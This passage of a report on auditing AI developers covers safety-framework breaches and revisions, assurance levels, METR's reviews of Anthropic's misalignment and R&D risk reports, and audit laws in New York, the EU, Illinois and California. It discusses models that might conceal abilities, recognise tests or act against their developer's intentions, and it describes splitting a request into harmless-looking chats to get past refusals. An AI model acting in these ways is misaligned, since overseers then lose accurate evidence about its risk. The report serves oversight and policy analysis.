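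The Midas Project, a campaign group, looks for individual breaches. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives xAI as the clearest case. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

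In another case, Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. In February 2026 it released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google first told the campaigners that its evaluations of the earlier model applied, then that it had carried out additional ones. An auditor with access could settle this, as with Tarnholt's late assessments, by asking for the additional evaluations and comparing their dates with the release date. Gallagher had only a spokesperson's answers. The group also picks cases that look like breaches, so its cases can't show how often companies keep their commitments.

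Companies can also change their written commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, which set out when a model is too dangerous to train or release. It counted 392 material changes in the eight revisions for which the developer had published a changelog or announcement but no marked-up text. Readers of the developer's own account could not fully identify 64 per cent of these changes, and for 30 per cent the account gave no hint. Changes that weakened a commitment were harder to identify than those that strengthened one. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did all the independent checks of Zhu's classifications, and agreement was lowest on how clearly a developer had announced a change.

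Zhu studied documents rather than conduct, but the findings matter for comparing the two. Auditors who have only the current policy will judge last year's conduct by this year's weaker promise. A version number isn't enough to prevent this, because developers had replaced nine files under the same label or web address. Tarnholt's auditor should therefore get a copy of the policy as it stood on the date of each release.

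None of these researchers could read internal records or interview staff privately. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal governance than one with more.

### Documents drafted by AI

An impact assessment used to take someone a day or two to write, so its existence was weak evidence that a person had thought about the change. A language model can now write one in a minute, or produce five missing assessments in an afternoon, all consistent with the release notes and with each other. Consistency between documents is therefore less reassuring than it used to be, because it now takes very little effort to fake.

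Using AI to write the draft isn't a failure in itself. A model may list harms that a busy product manager would have missed, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a person to write the text. The auditor has to find out whether anyone checked the draft and used it. Drafting with AI is different from fabricating evidence, the kind of misconduct Delve's critics alleged, but a manager who signs 12 pages without reading them may certify tests that never took place.

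The auditor can choose a few factual statements from the assessment and trace each to its source. If it states that staff tested 200 conversations in Polish, Tarnholt should be able to produce those conversations. The file history may show that the legal manager approved the document four minutes after the product manager created it. In an interview, the product manager should be able to name the most serious risk without looking at the document and explain what she changed because of it.

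Zhu gives a useful example of how to record a model's help. A Claude model produced the first classification of 710 commitments, with quotations to support each one, and Zhu checked 2,130 quoted fields against the originals and released the results. Zhu acknowledges that these checks show only that the quotations are accurate. Tarnholt could similarly keep the model's draft, the reviewer's edits and the sources, so that an auditor could see that the reviewer had deleted two irrelevant risks and added the one about vouchers.

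AI-written minutes may be better evidence than minutes written by a manager, who may leave out an embarrassing objection. But the software can attribute a remark to the wrong person or turn a suggestion into a decision. Tarnholt should have someone who attended correct the minutes within a few days, and keep the recording of any meeting that approved a significant change until after the next audit.

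## Auditing the developers of the most capable models

Tarnholt's auditor can examine almost everything that decides a refund except the rented model, which only its developer can open to inspection. That developer is a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a company could cause far worse harm than wrong refunds. Criminals could use its models to break into hospitals' computers, a rival could steal the models, or a model could act against its developer's intentions while working inside the company.

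An outsider can learn little about a developer's overall risk from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or from excellent published test results. The certificate covers how the developer manages AI within a scope that the developer proposed, and the results cover one product as it was on the day of the test.

### Right about a part, wrong about the company

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an auditor can examine one part correctly and still misjudge the developer.

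Treating a developer's most visible or best-behaved system as typical has been called "portfolio blindness". A developer also runs research models, early versions for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. On 15 July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was one it used only internally, called "Model 2" in its *Risk Report* (2026). An auditor who had tested every Anthropic product on sale that day would have missed it.

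In configuration drift, the model stays the same but the system around it changes. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's filter blocks 98 of 100 requests for help with making a poison. A month later the developer loosens the filter because chemistry students have complained, and it now blocks 80. The audit report still gives the old number. A rule that sends some users to a different model can also make an audit's findings outdated.

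Actions that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. A model may refuse to plan a burglary but answer harmless-looking questions about alarms, locks and delivery times in three separate chats, much as Tarnholt's agent split a refund into two harmless instalments.

Finally, an auditor may examine a well-guarded product and overlook the model weights. The public service may have logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but a thief who copies the weights from a poorly guarded server can run the model without these controls. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

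They conclude that auditors should focus mainly on the whole company, including its computing hardware and its decision-making. Hardware matters because even a secret training run needs chips. The argument is persuasive, but a team that has six weeks to audit a whole company will examine each system less closely than if it audited only one. It also has to judge "overall risk", which has no criterion as definite as Tarnholt's 200 euros. A narrow audit is still useful if the auditor lists the systems and configurations it left out.

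### The AI Assurance Levels

An auditor with more time and access can rule out more of these errors, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). In the table, black-box access means sending a model requests and reading its answers, grey-box access lets the auditor examine part of its inner workings, and white-box access lets the auditor examine all of them. Each level includes the access of the levels above it in the table.

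| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, including the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities, brief red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Possible already |
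| AAL-2: moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to several systems; samples of training and test logs; computing records; records of decisions and past incidents | Repeating some of the company's tests, longer red-teaming, checking that the tested model is the one in use, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3: high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring, and review of major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027 |
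| AAL-4: very high assurance | Continuous | Hardware and buildings, at short notice; logs that reveal tampering | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a developer ran 40 safety tests on a model, but its records list only 39 because the model failed the other one. An AAL-1 auditor reads the summary of the 39 and will learn of the failure only if the auditor's own tests happen to reveal it. An AAL-2 auditor may find the missing test in the logs or hear about it in an interview, but probably not if somebody has hidden it carefully. An AAL-3 auditor can compare the list of tests with records of everything the company's computers did and look for work that matches no listed test. An AAL-4 auditor checks the hardware in case the company has falsified the computing records too.

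The two lower levels therefore protect mainly against error. AAL-1 auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. AAL-2 auditors rely mostly on evidence they gather themselves, so they can expose sloppy work or a gap between policy and practice, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

AAL-3 should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, unless the company has tampered with the monitoring. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a determined cheat with ample resources, though a completely new method of evasion could still succeed. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms-control treaties, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it in order to trust each other on AI safety.

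They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing, so auditors' access is probably a harder problem than cost.

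"Limited assurance" at AAL-1 differs from the limited assurance that accountants give under ISAE 3000. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR is a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their models. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend.

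Anthropic supports this conclusion with eight claims, which work as successive lines of defence. It considers its models unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned in all situations without Anthropic having noticed. It expects its safeguards to prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned only in certain situations, but considers them only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is pervasive.

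The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to remove any passage or veto publication, but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. Their conclusion will therefore go out of date quickly, because developers keep making models more capable. The review appeared seven weeks after METR (2026) published its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

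Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious objection, because a method that produces a "low" rating whether the risk is low or high provides almost no evidence about the risk.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a reader starts out 80 per cent sure that the risk is low, which is odds of 4 to 1. Anthropic's methods would report "low" 95 per cent of the time if the risk were low, and 60 per cent of the time if it were high. After reading the report, the reader's odds should be

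$$4 \times \frac{0.95}{0.60} \approx 6.3$$

or about 86 per cent. If the methods missed a high risk only 5 per cent of the time, the odds would rise to 76 to 1, or almost 99 per cent. Better methods would therefore add far more confidence than a longer report based on the same ones.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, so the public still cannot judge them. The examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled reader of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders see internal documents.

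After Anthropic commented on the draft review, METR made minor changes to the wording and methodology but did not change any conclusions. Anthropic had already conceded part of the objection. In its report, it listed as limitations that its models might conceal more ability or recognise tests more often than it believes, and might be misaligned in situations that are hard to find, but it still rated the risk as low.

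This review reached AAL-1 at most on the scale of assurance levels. Its scope was broader than that of AAL-1, which covers a single system, because it considered company-wide monitoring and an unreleased model. But the reviewers ran no tests and interviewed no staff for the review, and had to trust that the internal report was accurate. METR had separately tested one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, in June on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026), but the tasks were not hard enough to establish the upper limit of the model's abilities. Together, the review and the test come close to AAL-1.

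Brundage and colleagues count METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic gave METR drafts of its report and other material. Three of Brundage's co-authors worked at METR, so the classification is not entirely independent. None of this work could rule out deliberate deception. If Anthropic had left an embarrassing failure out of its internal August report, the October reviewers would have had no way to find it.

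### Two reviews for contrast

Even a review of documents can change what a developer publishes. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of models automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR published an updated review next to the original, with an appendix on the differences.

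METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive other data. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

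The access for this assessment resembles AAL-2, but the work was narrower because it dealt with one question. It may also have been too short for AAL-2, which takes months. If it began with the new access that Anthropic announced on 15 October, it took about three weeks.

METR's greater access did not give the public more evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

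*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what readers of a public report can miss. Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered a factor above 2 plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording would fit a factor of 1.3 just as well, and a reader worried about runaway progress would want to know which was closer to the truth.

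### Access against secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Giving an evaluator copies of such information also increases the risk that it will be stolen.

METR (2026) reports two security incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security. But a developer that guards its weights well still puts its safety files at risk if it sends them to a less secure evaluator.

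One solution is for evaluators to work in the company's offices, so that fewer copies of its data leave the building. Anthropic has given six METR employees workspace and company equipment in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). However, a company that controls the evaluators' computers could in principle see which files they open. That hardly matters if the aim is to find honest mistakes, but it would be unacceptable at AAL-4.

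Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then have to check that the summary left out nothing important, which is difficult without seeing the original.

Preparing for an outside review can be useful even before the reviewers examine anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that while gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its own search for security incidents had missed.

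### Who controls what the public reads

Publication terms have varied widely, even for the same evaluator and developer. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, with ten working days of access to the model. It drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited the text, and METR approved the result. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer block publication under the terms announced on 15 October. EconoTimes adds that it can still require some redactions.

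Giving up the veto is a real concession, because a company with a veto can suppress an unwelcome conclusion entirely. But the November assessment shows how much a company can still withhold through redactions alone. The most useful safeguard in that agreement was METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers could not tell whether a conclusion had little evidence behind it or Anthropic had redacted the evidence.

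Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and developers do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She concludes that the evidence should be public, so that many people can argue about it and work out standards.

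Her objection is strongest when experts disagree about what the evidence means, as with the question in METR's October review, and weaker when the criteria are clear, such as whether a developer ran a promised test before release. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and a redacted one to the public. This protects secrets but prevents outside researchers from challenging the auditor's reasoning. A developer could partly meet Cotra's demand by publishing redacted evidence once it is too old to help competitors.

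### Dependence on the developer's goodwill

An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose its access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) resulted from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the design of the pilot, including a "silent exit option" for participants. For the same reason, METR objected only to the more important redactions and sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim.

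If companies can withdraw without public notice, the overall picture would also be biased. The companies with the most to hide have the most reason to leave, so the published results would come from the better-behaved ones. This is the same problem as portfolio blindness, but it applies to companies instead of models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

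Gyges is right that an evaluator lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A bank cannot turn its supervisor away, and an evaluator would need a legal basis, such as the audit duty in Illinois, to be in the same position. But he goes too far in denying that METR can be a meaningful check. A month after his article, METR published the judgement "far from adequate" about a company that could have vetoed its publication.

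Staff also move between developers and evaluators. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he left Anthropic and will soon join METR. Such people know where a developer's problems are likely to be, but may find it hard to judge former colleagues or their own past work. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions. For someone like Benton, a simpler rule might be enough at first, allowing him to advise on any company but not to help write conclusions about Anthropic.

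Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. A developer might dismiss a safety researcher and say she broke its rules on handling sensitive information, while she says she was only doing her job by answering an evaluator's questions.

Outsiders could not tell from these two accounts whether she had shared something she should have kept secret. Either way, colleagues who heard about the case might decide to tell evaluators as little as possible. Developers and evaluators could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before work starts, on what staff may disclose and through which channel. They could also promise not to punish anyone for staying within those limits.

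## Audits required by law

METR can examine Anthropic only while Anthropic agrees to it. A company cannot refuse an audit that the law requires, but most such laws still let it choose and pay its auditor, and some let it write many of the rules the auditor applies.

| Law | Who must have an audit | Criteria | Auditor | How often | Who sees the result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
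| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain automated hiring tools | A formula set by the city, with no pass mark | An independent auditor, no licence needed | Within the year before use | The public, as a summary | No penalty for bias under this law, only for a missing audit |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The Act's duties and any codes of conduct the company has joined | An independent firm | Yearly | Regulators, and the public with redactions | The company must respond within a month; fines can reach 6% of turnover |
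| EU AI Act, Article 43 | Providers of some high-risk systems | The Act's requirements, usually by way of standards | A notified body, which a national authority has approved | Before sale and after substantial changes | The provider, and authorities on request | No certificate, so no lawful sale in the EU |
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest frontier developers | The Act's duties and the developer's own framework | An independent third party with expertise in frontier safety, no licence needed | Yearly from 2028 | The state and the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
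| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Recognised standards, where they exist | A registered auditor from 2029 | No schedule | The audited company | No penalty for the audited company under these laws |

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires a bias audit when employers or employment agencies use software that scores or ranks candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

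The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

Suppose Tarnholt recruits in New York with a tool that picks applicants for interview. It receives 100 applications from each of four groups.

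| Applicants picked | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 54 of 200 |
| Black | 30 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 48 of 200 |
| Total | 54 of 200 | 48 of 200 | 102 of 400 |

The tool picks 24 per cent of women and 27 per cent of men, so the ratio for women is 0.24/0.27, or 0.89. The ratio for Black applicants is also 0.89. Since 1978, US agencies have treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, and both ratios are above that level. But the ratio for Black women is 0.18/0.30, or 0.60, which an auditor would miss by looking at sex and race separately.

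Tarnholt could publish the impact ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and a rejected applicant could cite the published ratio in court. The audit does not cover age or disability, or test whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers that published neither did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their recruiters' judgement outweighs the software's score, which takes the tool outside the city's definition. An outsider can't check that decision. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.60 has a good reason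 to decide this way, so the published ratios are probably better than those of the tools in use overall.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement. The department had received two complaints in two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made about hiring tools. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17 possible cases. Braidwood (2026) writes in *New York AI laws, the working playbook for April 2026* that the city has been rebuilding its enforcement since then. He runs a company that sells AI compliance services, so he benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

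Fines start at 500 dollars and rise to as much as 1,500 for later violations, and each day of use without an audit is a separate violation. An employer could therefore owe up to 44,000 dollars for 30 days of use, if the violations are detected.

While the city was writing its rules, the software trade group BSA objected that auditing was too young a field, without standards or professional oversight. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected that the city had defined the tools too narrowly. The evidence since then supports the second objection more clearly, because auditors were able to do the calculations, but employers could decide for themselves that they did not need an audit.

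### Large platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act avoids that problem because the European Commission designates the companies it covers. Much of what their auditors examine is AI, such as the systems that recommend videos, choose advertisements and remove posts.

The auditor must not have provided related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, must not provide them for 12 months afterwards, and may audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row. For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If any conclusion is not "positive", the auditor recommends a remedy, and the platform has a month to adopt it or explain why it won't.

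The first reports appeared in late 2024. Large accounting firms wrote most of them, but FTI, a consultancy, audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. Most of the overall opinions were negative, but a negative conclusion on one duty is enough to make the whole opinion negative. A platform with an independent 98 per cent chance of meeting each of 50 duties would have only a 36 per cent chance of meeting them all. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore more informative. In some reports, the auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often those of most interest to the public.

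Some duties are hard to turn into audit criteria. A platform has to handle users' reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner, and the Act doesn't define this in hours. Under the Commission's audit rules, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. If the platform has decided that five days is timely, the auditor can challenge that choice, but may find it easier to confirm that the platform handled reports within five days.

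Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that auditors who depend on a few very large clients might become too close to them. The run of negative opinions is some evidence against outright leniency, but an auditor could still be strict about missing paperwork and lenient about whether a recommendation system harms teenagers.

The Commission imposes fines. It issued its first under the Act in December 2025, fining X 120 million euros. It had opened that case two years earlier, before the first audit reports existed. So far, the audits have therefore done more to identify problems for companies to fix each year than to start enforcement cases.

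### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. In most cases the provider carries out this check itself.

| System | Who assesses it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
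| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under those laws, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The first duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 111 also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A provider that expects to struggle with the requirements therefore has a reason to launch early.

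If Tarnholt built its tool for ranking job applicants, it would test the tool, compile the technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark itself. It could use EN 18286 for its quality management system. No outside auditor would have to review the documents before the tool began scoring applicants, but authorities could later demand them and fine Tarnholt if the declaration was wrong.

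A notified body has much more power. It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, can ask for the training data, and can run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. Its certificates for biometric systems last up to four years, with periodic audits during that time. It must tell the authorities if it refuses or withdraws a certificate.

The Act's recitals justify self-assessment as a first phase on the grounds that professional certifiers had little experience with risks of this kind. Requiring outside assessment before notified bodies could provide it would have delayed harmless products along with dangerous ones. The European consumer organisation BEUC wanted outside assessment to be the rule for high-risk systems. Its case is strong for hiring, since applicants whom the software rejects unfairly may never find out and so be unable to complain. The certifiers'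 inexperience is also a weaker reason for self-assessment now that the postponement has given them 16 more months to learn.

The EU AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to undergo yearly third-party audits, but the European Commission can evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

### Illinois and the frontier developers

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers.

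The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, requires audits of "large frontier developers". The term covers developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above 500 million dollars in the previous year.

From 1 January 2028, each of them must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at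 which a model becomes dangerous, the security of model weights and the use of models inside the company.

From the same date, the developer must hire an auditor every year to examine whether it complies with Section 10 of the Act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, so the audit need not cover it. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a developer could hire its first auditor in late 2028 and publish the first report in 2029.

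The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking. The report states whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes material deviations, assesses internal controls and names the people who did the audit. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model, so an auditor could comply without doing even the brief testing included in the lowest AI Assurance Level.

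Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. These rules are looser than those for European platforms because they don't limit how many years the same auditor can serve and don't clearly ban the auditor from selling advice to the developer.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also explain the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows. The copy it sends to the state may have the same redactions. If an auditor found that a developer had ignored its own release threshold, and the developer redacted the details as a trade secret, the attorney general might have to open an investigation to learn what happened.

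A bad report carries no automatic penalty, but a developer violates the Illinois law if it fails to follow the framework or to have the audit done. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company in scope. The same company could owe $30 million under the European platform rules. Bad publicity and the loss of cautious customers may cost a developer more than the Illinois fine.

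Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from relying on developers' disclosures to checking them. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor, argued in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that safeguards should be in place before a preventable catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Their support may be sincere, but companies that already publish frameworks and work with evaluators would also spend less to comply than a new competitor would.

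The trade association NetChoice objected that there were no audit standards and no certified auditors, according to the blog anintent. This is largely true. The Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have general rules for examining compliance, but nobody has settled how much evidence is enough to conclude that a developer's safeguards work. The 18 months between signing and the first audits leave some time to write rules on this. The audit requirement also creates paying clients for certified auditors.

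A federal system may eventually replace the Illinois requirements. A developer can comply with the Illinois law by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits.

### California registers the auditors

California began by establishing a framework for third-party AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed the two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026 and said that recent incidents had shown the need for meaningful safeguards (Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

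SB 813 creates a designation for skilled auditors, the "independent verification organisation". The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for the designation by January 2028, covering expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

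The first version went much further. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that private bodies would have certified AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The presumption would have given developers strong reasons both to pay for an audit and to look for a lenient certifier. A later version replaced it with a state commission that would have written two levels of safety standard, a legal minimum and an advanced one, but the legislature dropped the commission too.

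From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers, sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" in California to register first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit would probably fall outside this definition, unless the client also wanted it to cover compliance with a California law.

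Auditors need little proof of skill to register. An auditor supplies its name, contact details, relevant certifications, the laws it works under, a short description and its standard procedure. It does not have to take an exam or name its owners. A firm that signed reports without testing anything could probably register, but it would be easier to catch afterwards because it must keep the evidence behind its conclusions for ten years, and anyone, including its own employees, can report it to the state.

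The rules on conduct are more demanding. Auditors may not judge their own work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the client in the past 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. The final version forbids this only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the client later still has a reason to be lenient.

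The report must disclose any part of the scope the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. This information would be very useful to a buyer, but the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the audited company. Licensed accountants who follow their own professional rules count as complying with most of these requirements, and complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy. This avoids duplicate rules, but the two sets of investigators may treat the same fault differently.

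Business groups' objections to two California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, are each reasonable, but together they leave no obvious way for a state to begin. In a letter on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and asked for professional standards and accountability first. When SB 813 proposed a commission to write standards, the Chamber replied that seven people could not have enough expertise for every industry, and the trade group TechNet warned of conflicting rules in different states. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill, sets out both letters.

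Supporters, including the Alliance for Secure AI, preferred a standing commission because technical rules written into a statute can be out of date before they apply. The final laws kept the working groups but dropped the commission, the only body that would have had to make decisions. The registry will also cost money to run, and state officials estimated the cost of the 2025 version of AB 1405 at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

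### The clause that New York dropped

New York nearly required audits before Illinois did. The original bill for the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but the final law omits this requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* seems to have lost its audit requirement before the legislature voted in June 2025. The bill's definition of permitted redactions mentioned an "audit report" when it was introduced, but not in the version the Senate passed. *From Transparency to Oversight*, by the law firm Kilpatrick, describes a yearly audit as part of the law that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. However, it cites the "A" print of the bill, while the amending law refers to the "B" print,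 so the firm probably worked from an older text.

The amendment replaced the whole Act, and the new list of sections in the New York State Senate's text has no heading for audits. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Companies that only use somebody else's model, as Tarnholt does, are not frontier developers under the amended Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

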